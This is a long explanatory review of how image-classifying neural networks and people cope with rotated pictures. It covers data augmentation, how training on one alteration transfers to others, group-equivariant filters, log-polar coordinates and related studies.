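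The model of Serre and colleagues was much simpler than VGG16 and also had this tolerance, so depth is probably not the only way to achieve it.

In another test, the researchers cut each 256 × 256 pixel picture into square patches and shuffled them. Accuracy held up with 16 patches, each 64 pixels wide, but fell sharply for all networks with 64 patches, each 32 pixels wide. The full network evidently relied on features between 32 and 64 pixels across, such as a head or a stretch of fur, and did not need them to be in their usual arrangement. Networks of medium depth did better on shuffled pictures than the deepest ones, as one would expect if their filters cover smaller areas.

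This could explain some of the tolerance of rotation. Turning a picture moves an animal's head to a new place, which does little harm if the network would recognise the head anywhere. But turning also tilts the head, while shuffling leaves every patch upright, so the shuffling test covers only the change of position. The result also depends on the question being broad, because a patch of fur is often enough to identify something as an animal but rarely enough to identify its species.

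### What a "no" depends on

Most ImageNet labels that are not animals are man-made objects. A network can therefore do well on the animal question by detecting man-made objects and answering "animal" for everything else, even if it has learned little about animals.

Jérémie and Perrinet found this overlap when they gave each network the other's pictures. The network trained to detect artifacts confidently classified animal pictures as free of artifacts, and the network trained to detect animals confidently classified artifact pictures as free of animals. They then built a stricter test in which the pictures without an animal had no artifacts either. Accuracy dropped but stayed above 0.8, so the animal network had also learned something about animals themselves. The pictures used by Serre and colleagues have the same overlap.

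The overlap makes the rotation results harder to interpret. In the 2022 version, the overlap persisted when the pictures were rotated, so some of the networks' apparent tolerance may come from detecting man-made objects at any angle. Testing the networks on rotated pictures from the stricter set would show how much tolerance remains for animals, but the paper reports no such scores.

If VGG16 had already trained on some of the test photographs, it had seen them upright or mirrored, never rotated. That familiarity would raise the upright score more than the rotated one, making the damage from rotation look larger than it is. The 0.95 on the pictures of Serre and colleagues is probably a better estimate of how well VGG16 does on new photographs, although those pictures are also harder.

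### Repetitions by the same group

The study seems to have no independent replication or published reply. The closest thing to a replication is the series of versions that Jérémie and Perrinet released before publication. Across these and the final paper, the network trained with AutoAugment averaged 89% to 91% over all angles, and the one with eight layers removed averaged 73% to 74%. The main numbers are therefore stable, at least in work by the same researchers.

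The standard retrained network averaged 90.3% over all angles. A second network, retrained only on gray pictures, averaged 89.5%, and a third, retrained on pictures of different sizes, averaged 89.2%. Training without colour therefore hardly affected the tolerance of rotation, whereas GoogLeNet probably coped with rotated fruit because it relied on colour. A network that detects animals at any angle must be using shape or texture for most of its answers.

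All of these experiments used VGG16, which Jérémie and Perrinet chose for its good balance of accuracy and simplicity and because its responses resemble recordings from the visual system reasonably well. The effect of augmentation probably does not depend on VGG16, since it agrees with what Engstrom and colleagues found with other networks and pictures. The results on removing layers and shuffling patches have no such support.

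## Does training on altered pictures carry over to anything else?

VGG16 learned to tolerate rotation when its training pictures were altered, but it is less clear what else such training improves. Training on one alteration rarely helps with a different one, so a network trained on rotated animals probably won't cope better with blurred animals. Networks can recognise an object at an angle they never saw it at, if they saw enough other objects turned that way. Tolerance learned on one category, such as animals, also spreads to others, such as furniture, in a network's internal responses, but often not in its answers.

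### People and networks on twelve alterations

Geirhos and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using their test with 16 everyday categories. They ran twelve experiments, each altering the pictures in a different way. Two changed only the colours. One removed them, and the other swapped each for its opposite at the same brightness. Five others lowered the contrast, blurred the picture, kept only its fine detail, added random noise or rotated it. The remaining five scrambled the picture in more technical ways, for example by displacing small parts of it.

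Five or six people took part in most experiments, and three in the grayscale one. They had 1.5 seconds to click on a category, and nobody saw the same photograph twice within an experiment. In the rotation experiment, each person classified 1,280 pictures, 20 per category at each of the four orientations.

The researchers then tested GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, three CNNs trained on ImageNet. People and networks did about equally well on grayscale pictures and on those with swapped colours. People were more accurate with all ten other alterations, by a little for low contrast and by a lot for rotation, noise and blur. The networks had an advantage, because the photographs came from ImageNet's training set and they had already trained on the upright colour versions.

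The networks' answers also became biased toward certain categories as the pictures got harder. ResNet-152 labeled almost every very noisy picture a bottle, while people still chose all 16 categories about equally often.

To find out whether training could close the gap, Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several alterations. The table shows the accuracy of four of these networks. A random guess is right 6.25% of the time.

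| Test pictures | People | Trained on colour | Trained on gray | Trained on rotation | Trained on uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, upright | 88.5% | 96.7% | 90.6% | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Gray, upright | 86.6% | 87.8% | 95.6% | 90.5% | 9.8% |
| Gray, turned 90° | 78.5% | 36.5% | 43.3% | 89.0% | 8.0% |
| Blurred | 49.8% | 21.1% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 20.6% |
| Uniform noise | 45.6% | 6.2% | 7.3% | 6.0% | 80.3% |
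| Salt-and-pepper noise | not tested | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.2% |

The network trained on colour pictures is the natural one to compare with people. It matched them on gray pictures only because it had scored higher than they did on colour ones. Removing colour reduced its margin above chance by about 10%, and people's by about 2%.

The rotated pictures were also gray, so they should be compared with upright gray pictures. Relative to those, a quarter turn reduced people's margin above chance by about 10% and the network's by 63%. People's loss was larger than the 3% they lost on upside-down pictures in the animal task, perhaps because choosing among 16 categories is harder. Some of their loss may also be due to the mask, which was stronger in the rotation experiment than in the grayscale one.

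### From one alteration to another

Every network beat people on the alteration it had trained on. The one trained on rotated pictures scored 89.0% on quarter turns, about ten points higher than people. A network with the standard design and training procedure can therefore handle rotation if its training pictures include it.

But the network trained on gray pictures was no better at handling other alterations. On blurred pictures it scored 8.3%, while the network trained on colour pictures scored 21.1%. Training on gray pictures seemed to help with rotation, raising accuracy from 36.5% to 43.3%, but the rotated test pictures were also gray, so the network may only have been better at handling the missing colour.

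Training most clearly failed to carry over between two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel's brightness. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. A network trained on uniform noise scored 80.3% on it, compared with 45.6% for people. The same network scored only 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, which is no better than guessing. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 79.4% on that and 10.2% on uniform noise. Geirhos and colleagues did not measure people on salt-and-pepper noise, though informal comparisons suggested that they would do about as well as on uniform noise.

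The network trained on uniform noise also failed on clear photographs, correctly classifying 8.1% in colour and 9.8% in gray. Its training pictures were all gray with contrast reduced to 30%, so clear pictures at full contrast were as far outside its training data as pictures with a new kind of noise.

More variety in training didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained one network on eight kinds of pictures, including rotated, blurred and uniformly noisy ones, but left out salt-and-pepper noise. The network did well on all eight, and its accuracy on quarter turns, about 80%, was close to that of people. On salt-and-pepper noise it scored 13.6%. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise but not on uniform noise scored 11.0% on uniform noise. So a single network can handle many alterations, but it seems to need examples of each.

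Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, found much the same with simpler pictures. They trained networks on objects that varied in only one respect (position, size, in-plane rotation, viewpoint, brightness or contrast), then tested each network on the other five. Training on brightness helped with contrast and vice versa, but no other training carried over. This makes sense, because brightness and contrast both change pixel values without moving anything in the picture. Training on objects in different positions didn't help with rotation, even though rotation also moves an object's parts.

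There is some evidence of wider carry-over. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) trained six CNNs on pictures with Gaussian noise, in which small changes to a pixel are more common than large ones. The networks then did much better on three other kinds of noise, including impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise, and also improved on heavily compressed pictures. They improved only slightly on blurred pictures, and not at all on most of the 19 kinds of damage in the test.

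The results may differ because Jang and Tong started from networks already trained on clear ImageNet photographs, whereas Geirhos and colleagues started from random weights. Including clear pictures in training isn't enough by itself. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network half on clear colour pictures and half on pictures with uniform noise, it still scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise. The studies also used different amounts and types of noise, so the cause is unknown. In both, though, the benefit of training carried over at most to similar kinds of damage.

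### Which layers have to change

A network can learn to tolerate rotation without relearning everything. Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested which layers matter. They used two small CNNs with pictures from CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits from MNIST.

Networks trained on upright digits lost about 55 percentage points of accuracy when the digits were rotated by random angles. They still got about 40% right, where chance is 10%, partly because a 0 looks much the same at any angle. Networks trained on rotated digits were only one or two points less accurate on upright digits than networks trained on upright ones, which is a small loss given that they handled every angle with the same number of weights.

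The researchers then copied a network trained on upright pictures and retrained one layer of the copy at a time on rotated pictures. Retraining any layer helped a little. Retraining layers near the end helped most, except for the last one, which helped less than the layers before it.

As in the experiment by Kheradpisheh and colleagues, the convolutional layers evidently pass on enough information about a rotated object for a later layer to use, but some of it is lost before the last layer. In one of the networks, the last layer received only 64 numbers for digits and 128 for CIFAR-10. The layer that produced these numbers had learned to keep information that helps tell upright pictures apart, and its training did not reward keeping anything else.

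Jérémie and Perrinet seem to have had more success with VGG16's last layer on the animal task, if the other layers stayed fixed. That layer had far more numbers to work with, and the task required only a yes/no classification.

Which layer is retrained may also affect how widely the benefit spreads. Early layers detect edges and simple textures, which all categories share, while late layers respond to combinations of these that are more typical of particular categories. A network that learns to tolerate rotation mainly in its late layers may therefore learn it separately for each category.

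### Objects at angles they never showed

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, studied how networks handle angles missing from their training. They trained networks to identify which of 50 computer-modeled airplanes a picture showed. The training pictures showed between 10 and 40 of the airplanes from all directions and the rest in only a narrow set of orientations, such as a full turn about one axis with very little tilt about the other two. The researchers then tested the networks on these remaining airplanes, in orientations where the networks had never seen them. They repeated the experiment with 50 cars and with 50 irregular figures made of blocks.

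Every training set contained 200,000 pictures, regardless of how many airplanes were shown from all directions. Any improvement when more airplanes were shown this way therefore could not be due to a larger training set.

The networks recognised the remaining airplanes in some new orientations but not in others. Seeing more of the other airplanes from all directions helped, but only with orientations that could be produced by rotating a familiar view in the image plane. For example, a network that had seen an airplane only from the side could learn to recognise that side view turned on its end, but not the airplane's front, even after seeing many other airplanes from the front.

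This limit is reasonable because turning an object in depth reveals parts that were hidden, and one can't reliably infer what those parts look like from other airplanes.

Cooper and colleagues expressed the pattern as a model that predicts which new orientations will be easy. An orientation scores high if it is a small turn away from a familiar one, if the turn is close to an in-plane rotation, or if the object's outline resembles a familiar outline. An airplane seen from below, for example, has nearly the same outline as one seen from above.

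The researchers also suggest how the carry-over might arise. A unit in the network may learn to respond to a certain type of wing at any angle because several airplanes with such wings appeared from all directions. The unit will then also respond to that wing on an airplane that appeared from only a few directions. Their measurements of individual units support this explanation, which requires only that objects share parts, so the network need not have learned anything general about rotation.

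Four networks showed the same behaviour, including a vision transformer, which does not slide filters across the picture. The limits therefore don't seem to be specific to CNNs. But the results do not show that a network can tolerate an angle that no object had in training, because training included airplanes seen from every angle.

### Categories with few examples

In real collections of pictures, some categories have far more examples than others. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, asked whether the tolerance a network learns on large categories carries over to small ones. Their categories were 49 handwritten Japanese characters, with each example turned by a random angle. The largest category had 4,828 examples and the smallest had 5. They repeated the experiment with 30 different orderings of the categories so that the result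 would not depend on which characters were common.

They measured tolerance by how much a network's probabilities changed when they turned a test picture x into a new picture x′:

D = Σⱼ p(j | x) log [p(j | x) / p(j | x′)]

Here p(j | x) is the probability the network gives to category j. If the turn doesn't change the probabilities, D is 0. If the network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two characters before the turn, and 0.5 to each after it, D is about 0.37. The researchers averaged D over many pictures and turns, separately for each category.

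The networks were tolerant of rotation for characters with thousands of examples, and steadily less tolerant for characters with fewer. The same happened when the researchers varied background brightness or stroke thickness.

Small categories have fewer characters as well as fewer angles. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues ran a further test in which every category had the same number of original characters, but the larger categories had more rotated copies of them. The networks were still less tolerant of rotation in categories with fewer copies, which suggests that the problem was mainly a lack of examples at different angles.

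Showing the small categories more often during training reduced the problem but did not remove it, as expected, since repeating five pictures doesn't add any new angles. The researchers also trained a second network to copy the alterations found in large categories and apply them to small ones. This made the classifier more tolerant of changes in background and stroke thickness. They did not try it with rotation, because they knew of no network of this type that had learned to rotate pictures. Ordinary software can rotate the pictures in every category, so a second network isn't needed for that.

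### New categories and internal responses

Biscione and Bowers reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained seven standard CNNs on computer models from ten categories, such as benches, buses and knives, varying one property at a time. They then tested the networks on ten categories not used in training, including airplanes, chairs and guitars.

A network has no output for a category it never learned, so the researchers compared its internal responses. They showed the network a target object and five candidates, one of which was the same object with a different alteration. The network was correct if its response to the target was most similar to its response to that same object. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. When tested on the type of alteration they were trained on, networks were right about 90% of the time for rotation and about as often for changes in position, size, brightness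 or contrast, but only about 70% of the time for changes in viewpoint.

High similarity alone would not prove much, because a network could respond in the same way to everything. Biscione and Bowers therefore also used a measure that takes this into account:

adjusted invariance = (I − U) / (1 − U)

I is the average similarity between responses to two versions of the same object, and U is the average similarity between responses to different objects. If I is 0.9 and U is 0.6, the measure is 0.75. If responses to two versions of one object are only as similar as responses to different objects, the measure is 0. The trained networks scored high for new objects at most angles. In networks trained only on upright objects, the similarity between responses to the same object fell quickly, even after small turns.

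An eighth network was trained to classify two pictures as showing the same object or different ones, a task on which guessing is right half the time. After training on rotated objects, it was right on 96.6% of pairs from new categories, and on 92.9% when the pictures were photographs of real things like cups and horses. A network trained without rotation scored 50.6% and 51.9%. In the standard networks, five objects in each of the ten training categories were enough for strong tolerance.

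This seems to contradict the finding about Japanese characters, possibly because the studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured the final probabilities, which depend on the last layer as well as the features before it, while Biscione and Bowers measured only the features. A network may produce similar features for an upright and a turned guitar without having learned to label both as guitars.

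The small categories in the study of characters were also at a disadvantage compared with completely new ones. The network was trained to label a handful of examples from them at a few angles. Features that worked only at those angles were enough to lower the loss, so training did not favor features that worked at all angles. Biscione and Bowers avoided this problem because they did no training on the new categories.

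The pictures also differed. The computer models of objects had no texture and stood on a black background. A guitar is easy to tell from a chair, while some of the Japanese characters probably differ by little more than a stroke. The objects in Biscione and Bowers's training categories also appeared in many altered versions, but most of the characters had few examples.

Biscione and Bowers acknowledge that their result might not hold in practice. A network must be trained on new categories before it can recognize them, and if the new pictures are all upright, this training may erase the tolerance the network had learned. Their earlier experiments with shifted objects showed that this can happen, although it was less likely when the new pictures were simpler than the old ones.

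Tolerance to altered pictures can be valuable if it carries over. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) describes experiments that trained networks on one set of pictures and then applied them to another. The results depended greatly on whether the first set varied in the same ways as the second, and much less on the number of training pictures, the type of network or the choice of categories.

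### When a network can fill in a missing angle

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, offer a theory of when what a network learns from some categories should carry over to others. They first trained networks on handwritten digits rotated to eight evenly spaced angles, but left out the upright version of one digit, such as 5. If a network could learn from the other digits what rotation does, it should recognise an upright 5.

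The CNN, a vision transformer and a simpler network all did far worse on the missing pictures than on other new pictures. Training for more than 1,000 passes didn't help. The networks improved as the researchers used more angles, and with enough angles they succeeded. With eight angles, the closest 5 to upright that the networks saw in training is tilted by 45 degrees. With 36 angles, it would be tilted by only 10 degrees and look almost the same as an upright one.

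The theory treats a network as a measure of similarity between pictures, called a kernel. This is exact only for networks with infinitely wide layers. Take two categories, each with pictures at N evenly spaced angles, and arrange the 2N pictures in a ring so that the categories alternate. A Fourier transform splits the similarities around the ring into 2N frequencies with strengths λ₀, λ₁, and so on. In this simple case, if one picture is missing from training, the network classifies it correctly when

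(1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩ < 1,

where ⟨1/λ⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all frequencies. The strength λ_N belongs to the frequency that alternates in step with the categories. It equals a picture's total similarity to its own category at all angles, itself included, minus its total similarity to the other category.

For example, suppose there are four angles, and a picture has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.6 to its quarter turns, 0.5 to its half turn and 0.3 to every picture in the other category. Then λ_N is 2.7 − 1.2 = 1.5, the average of 1/λ is about 1.95, and the ratio is 0.34, so the network gets the missing picture right. If the similarity to the other category rises to 0.6, λ_N falls to 0.3 and the ratio rises to 1.47, so the network gets it wrong.

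Carry-over therefore succeeds if the two categories look different enough, or if the angles are close enough together. When the angles are close, neighbouring pictures become almost identical, some of the λ values become very small, and the average in the denominator grows. Either way, the network recognises the missing picture because it resembles familiar pictures of the same category, not because the network has learned that rotation leaves a digit's identity unchanged. Perin and Deny conclude that standard networks have no mechanism for learning such a rule from data unless it is built into their design.

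This conclusion may be too strong for ordinary networks. The theory assumes that the measure of similarity stays fixed during training, but real networks change it as they learn new features. This could explain why seeing more airplanes from all directions helped in the experiments of Cooper and colleagues, and why seeing rotated buses and benches helped with guitars. Perin and Deny mention the assumption, but point out that the theory matched the behaviour of all the ordinary networks they trained on digits. Digits are a hard case, though, because the categories look alike and share few parts that would identify them at every angle.

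### Do people carry over more?

People cope with alterations that they have probably never seen, so training might carry over more for them than for networks. Jang and Tong tested this with noise. In their first experiment, 20 people practised on 800 gray photographs from 16 categories over four sessions of about an hour. Each picture started as pure noise and slowly became clearer until the person was ready to name the object. Before and after training, the researchers measured how much noise people could tolerate in new pictures shown for 200 milliseconds. People could tolerate more noise after training, so they had not simply memorised the training pictures.

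In the second experiment, 16 people practised only on animals and another 16 only on inanimate objects such as teapots, couches and jeeps. Everyone then took the test on both categories. Everyone who had practised on animals could tolerate more noise in new pictures of animals, but as a group they did not improve on objects. Of those who had practised on objects, 13 improved on objects, but the group as a whole did not improve on animals. The evidence for a difference between trained and untrained categories was clear in the first group and weaker in the second.

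Practice carried over to new pictures of the same categories, but not from animals to objects or from objects to animals. People seem to have learned how particular kinds of things look in noise. If they had learned to filter out the noise itself, they should have improved on everything.

Six CNNs that had trained only on clear photographs gained more widely than people did from the same pictures. They improved most on the kind of object they trained on, but also moderately on the other kind. This doesn't make them better learners than people, because the networks started far behind. When Jang and Tong first brought the networks up to people's starting level by training them on moderately noisy pictures of all 16 categories, further training helped only with the kind of object in the training pictures, as it did for people.

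The researchers traced these two effects to different layers of VGG-19. When only the first four layers could change, training on either kind of object helped with both. When only layers 13 to 19 could change, nearly all the benefit was for the kind of object used in training. This fits the idea that early layers learn features useful for all pictures, while later ones learn about particular categories. Perhaps people have already learned, from years of seeing things in rain, snow and poor light, what the early layers of a network still had to learn. People's broad robustness would then reflect varied experience rather than a special ability to generalise from a few examples.

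The experiment cannot show how people came to tolerate rotation. Early layers can reduce noise in pictures of any object by averaging neighbouring pixels, but no similar local operation can turn a picture upright. If tolerance of rotation depends more on late layers, as the retraining experiments suggest, it should be even more tied to particular categories. People's difficulty with upside-down faces also suggests this, since it persists despite a lifetime of seeing other things at odd angles. A direct test would train people on unfamiliar objects, some shown at every angle and others only upright, and then check whether they recognise the second group when rotated.

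## Can robustness to rotation be built into the network?

Training on rotated pictures teaches a network to tolerate rotation mainly in the categories that were rotated during training. A designer can instead build the tolerance into the network, so that it also covers categories with only upright training pictures. One method rotates the filters, another changes the picture's coordinates, and a third rotates the network's internal representation until it matches a familiar view. Changing the coordinates has worked on a large set of rotated photographs, but it makes the network depend heavily on its fixation point.

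### Every filter in four orientations

An ordinary CNN detects rotated features only if it learns rotated copies of its filters during training. Cohen and Welling proposed a group-equivariant network, which makes these copies automatically. It rotates each filter by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and slides all four versions across the picture. The four versions share a single set of learned weights.

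Write g(v) for the brightness at position v, w for the filter, and R for a quarter turn anticlockwise. The version turned by k quarter turns gives this response at position u:

h(u, k) = Σ g(v) w(R⁻ᵏ(v − u)), with k = 0, 1, 2 or 3.

If the picture makes a quarter turn, substituting z = R⁻¹v gives the new response:

h′(u, k) = h(R⁻¹u, k − 1),

where k − 1 wraps round, so that 3 comes before 0. Each feature map turns with the picture and takes the place of the next one. For example, the four versions of the Sobel filter give 4, 0, 0 and 0 on a patch with a bright right column. On the same patch turned by 90 degrees, they give 0, 4, 0 and 0. The response is as strong as before, and its place in the list shows the edge's orientation.

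In the second layer, every filter has separate weights for each of the four orientation maps. The software turns a filter by rotating the weights within each map and moving them to the next map. This changes a filter for an upright T into one for a T on its side, which an ordinary network would have to learn separately. The same procedure works in every later layer.

After the last convolution, the network keeps only the largest of the four responses. In the Sobel example, the largest response in both lists is 4. If the final layers also treat all positions alike, the network gives the same answer for all four orientations of a picture.

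This holds for any weights, even random ones, as long as the steps that shrink the feature maps are also symmetric. It therefore applies even to categories with only five training examples, for which Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary networks tolerated rotation poorly. The answer is guaranteed to stay the same, but it may still be wrong.

This approach requires more computation and memory. An ordinary layer that turns 20 feature maps into 20 new ones uses 400 small grids of weights, one for each pair of maps. Cohen and Welling instead used 10 filters in four orientations, which gives 40 maps. Turning 40 maps into 40 new ones takes 1,600 grids, but only 400 are independent, since the others are turned copies. The number of weights therefore stays the same, while computation roughly quadruples and the feature maps take twice as much memory.

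### What the four orientations achieve

Cohen and Welling tested the design on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. An ordinary CNN had an error rate of 5.03%, while a group-equivariant one with about the same number of weights had 2.28%. The design helped even though both networks had trained on rotated digits.

A third network kept only the largest of the four responses after every layer, instead of only at the end, and had an error rate of 3.21%. Discarding orientation early leaves later layers with information that an edge is present but not which way it runs, so they cannot detect whether the parts of a digit fit together. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) lowered the error further, with a similar number of weights, by using the same pattern of weights for all the orientation maps within a filter.

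The design also helps with upright pictures. On CIFAR-10, rotated filters reduced one network's error rate from 9.44% to 8.84%, and adding mirrored filters reduced it to 7.59%. This is probably because edges and corners occur at many angles even in upright objects. Cohen and Welling did not test rotated photographs.

The method suits pictures with no natural top, such as the microscope images of tissue to which *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applied it. In that paper, a network that classifies a picture discards orientation at the last step, while one that outlines a region keeps it so that the outline turns with the picture.

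The guarantee covers only quarter turns. A photograph turned by 60 degrees is a quarter turn away from the same photograph turned by −30 degrees, so the network gives both the same answer, apart from effects of cropping. Its accuracy therefore repeats every 90 degrees, and any tilt is equivalent to one of at most 45 degrees. Within that range, the network is no better protected than an ordinary CNN and has to learn from tilted training pictures.

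Adding more orientations narrows the gap but requires more computation, and on a square grid the software has to estimate the weights of the new filters. Cohen and Welling suggest a hexagonal grid of pixels, which would allow six exact orientations.

### Turning rotation into a shift

Convolution already handles shifts well, so another solution is to describe the picture in coordinates where a rotation is a shift. Log-polar coordinates do this. They give each point's direction θ from a chosen fixation point and the logarithm of its distance r:

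ρ = log₂ r

Rotating the picture by an angle α about the fixation point changes (ρ, θ) to (ρ, θ + α). Enlarging it by a factor s changes (ρ, θ) to (ρ + log₂ s, θ). If the software redraws the picture on a grid with θ along one side and ρ along the other, both changes become shifts. When the picture is rotated, columns that leave one side of the grid return on the other. On a grid with 224 directions, a 45-degree rotation shifts everything by 28 columns, so oblique angles are no harder to handle than right angles.

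The logarithm also gives each doubling of the distance from the centre the same number of rows, so the grid samples the centre finely and the edges coarsely, as the human eye does.

In *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jérémie, Daucé and Perrinet (2026) retrained ResNet-101 on log-polar versions of ImageNet photographs, with all 1,000 labels. For comparison, they retrained the same network on ordinary photographs seen through a round window. They trained both networks first with the fixation point in the middle of the photograph, then on crops centred on the labelled object, using boxes that people had drawn around it.

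| Network | Upright | Hardest single angle | Worst angle for each picture | Worst fixation for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-101 | 81.7% | 66.8% | 46.1% | 55.9% |
| Ordinary, middle of photograph | 78.5% | 64.3% | 39.3% | 52% |
| Log-polar, middle of photograph | 74.3% | 71.6% | 47.0% | 8% |
| Ordinary, centred on object | 82.5% | 68.1% | 37.4% | 57.5% |
| Log-polar, centred on object | 77.4% | 76.4% | 55.4% | 10.1% |

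The log-polar network was about equally accurate at every angle. When centred on the object, it lost about 1% of its upright accuracy at the hardest angle, while the ordinary network lost 17%. The round window leaves no empty corners, so corners cannot explain why the ordinary network did worse on turned pictures, a question earlier tests had left open.

The average accuracy is flat, but individual answers change with the angle. When the researchers chose the most damaging angle for each picture, the centred log-polar network's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 55.4%. This means it was wrong at some angle on about 28% of the pictures it classified correctly when upright. The average stayed flat because the network classified other pictures correctly only when they were turned. One likely reason the answers change is that CNNs are not fully invariant to shifts, as Azulay and Weiss showed, so converting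 rotations into shifts cannot make them fully invariant to rotation.

The log-polar networks were four to five percentage points less accurate on upright pictures than the ordinary networks. Their greater drawback is sensitivity to the choice of fixation point. A rotation is a shift in log-polar coordinates only if the picture turns about the fixation point, and moving that point distorts the whole grid. The researchers tried 121 fixation points for each picture and counted only the worst result. The centred log-polar network scored 10.1% on this test, and the ordinary one scored 57.5%.

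Jérémie and colleagues see this sensitivity as useful for finding objects. They looked for the fixation point at which the network gave the correct label the highest probability. This point lay inside the box around the object for 85% of the pictures with the log-polar network, compared with 79% with the ordinary network. Accuracy at these points rose to about 96%, but the method requires knowing the correct label in advance, so it shows only how much a good choice of fixation could help.

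The researchers also asked the animal question on a separate collection of 10,015 photographs. All the networks answered correctly for about 95% of them, but every photograph contained an animal. The researchers report no scores for rotated versions.

### Does the eye's layout explain human robustness?

The human visual field maps onto the primary visual cortex in a roughly log-polar layout. Cottrell, Kulkarni and Gahl (2024), in *Euclidean coordinates are the wrong prior for models of primate vision*, argue that models of vision should start from this layout. They suggest that people make up for the tolerance of shifts it loses by looking at an object from several fixation points. They also say that their model explains why people struggle with upside-down faces, even though the model is invariant to rotation.

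The log-polar layout alone is unlikely to explain how people recognise turned animals at a glance. Guyonneau and colleagues showed their pictures to the left and right of where people were looking, so turning a picture about its own centre did not simply shift it in log-polar coordinates centred on the gaze. People had to recognise the animal before they moved their eyes to it, yet turning the picture hardly changed their accuracy.

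### Turning the internal representation

Another approach is to have the network rotate its representation of a picture until it resembles a familiar one. Dinh and Deny (2026) tried this in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* with blue handwritten digits on random black-and-white backgrounds.

Their encoder is a single layer that represents a picture as 70 numbers, z. Multiplying z by a matrix φ, called a latent operator, should have the same effect on these numbers as turning the digit by 36 degrees. In the simplest version, the numbers form rings of ten, and φ moves each number one place round its ring. If z represents the upright digit, φᵏz represents the digit after k such turns, and φ⁻ᵏ undoes them.

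During training, the network received pairs of pictures of the same digit, each turned by a known angle of up to 72 degrees in either direction. It used φ to undo both turns. The loss was low if the two results matched and the classifier named the digit correctly. At test time the angle was unknown, so the network tried all ten turns, compared the results with 2,000 stored examples, and classified the closest match.

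A network with the same layers but no operator scored 77% on upright digits and between 25% and 32% at angles outside the training range. With the operator, the score was about 86% at every angle. It rose to about 96% when the researchers supplied the correct angle, so most of the remaining mistakes came from the network choosing the wrong angle. A network that had to learn φ from the pictures did about as well as one with φ built in.

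The method works at new angles because a turn of 144 degrees, for example, is two turns of 72 degrees. It therefore has the mechanism that Perin and Deny found missing in ordinary networks.

But the test was very simple. The comparison network also had a single-layer encoder, so it was much weaker than a modern CNN. Training required pictures with known angles. Dinh and Deny acknowledge that nobody has shown such methods to work out of distribution on large and complex collections.

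### A model of mental rotation

People sometimes seem to turn objects in their minds. In 1971, Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of figures made of cubes and asked whether the two figures were the same or mirror images. Response times grew by about one second for every 60 degrees of rotation between the figures.

Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, built a three-part model of mental rotation. The first part turns each picture into a three-dimensional grid of numbers, which the model can rotate like a solid object. The second describes the figure as a series of steps from cube to cube, such as up, left or back. The third compares the two descriptions and either outputs "same" or "mirror image" or triggers a turn of 90 or 180 degrees. After a turn, the model describes the figure again and repeats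 the comparison.

The researchers tested the model on figures it had not trained on, turned in depth by 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees. It was right 96% of the time. People were right 91% of the time when they could only imagine the rotation, and 95% when they could turn one figure with a joystick. Both the model and the people usually made one turn when the figures differed in angle. But the model did not tend to make mistakes on the same pairs as people did.

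Two further tests suggest that this machinery is unnecessary for recognising turned photographs. A version of the model that compared the descriptions without turning anything scored 97%. Ordinary single-pass networks trained on the same task did no better than guessing on new figures turned in depth, but succeeded when the figures turned only in the plane of the picture.

Mental rotation is too slow to explain quick recognition, since turning an upside-down animal upright would take three seconds at the rate Shepard and Metzler measured.

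### When a turn changes the answer

Dinh and Deny left out the digit 9 because a rotated 9 can look like a 6. This ambiguity is the standard objection to full rotation invariance. If a classifier gives both digits the same answer and there are equally many of each, it can be right on at most half of them.

The problem is smaller for handwriting than for printed digits. Cohen and Welling's test included all ten digits, and half turns did not change their network's answers. If every 9 had been an exact upside-down 6, the network would have misread about 10% of the digits, but its error rate was 2.28%. Most handwritten 9s evidently differ slightly from upside-down 6s.

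With photographs, full invariance to rotation rarely makes a network confuse two categories, but it can discard useful information. The label "car" fits a car on its wheels or on its roof, but the car's orientation can show that it has been in an accident. Data augmentation can have the same drawback. According to *Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning* (2023), it makes a network's representations less useful for later tasks that depend on the property the network was trained to ignore.

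One solution is to keep the orientation and discard it only when the task doesn't depend on it. Suppose a filter for a loop with a tail is applied at four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and gives the responses 5, 0, 0 and 0 to a 6, and 0, 0, 5 and 0 to a 9. Keeping only the largest response gives 5 in both cases. A final layer with the weights 1, 0, −1 and 0 gives 5 for the 6 and −5 for the 9, which distinguishes them. The filters still share their weights across orientations, and another final layer could ignore orientation for a different task.

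Another solution is partial invariance, which covers only a limited range of angles. For example, a network could average its probabilities over tilts of up to an angle a either way:

p̄(j | x) = (1/2a) ∫ p(j | R_θ x) dθ, with θ running from −a to a.

When the range a is 30 degrees, the average smooths out small tilts without turning a 6 upside down. The designer can choose a, or the network can learn it. In 2020, Benton and colleagues proposed learning invariances from the training data. But if all the training pictures are upright, the loss alone doesn't favor a wide range, so the network still needs rotated examples or a built-in preference for invariance.

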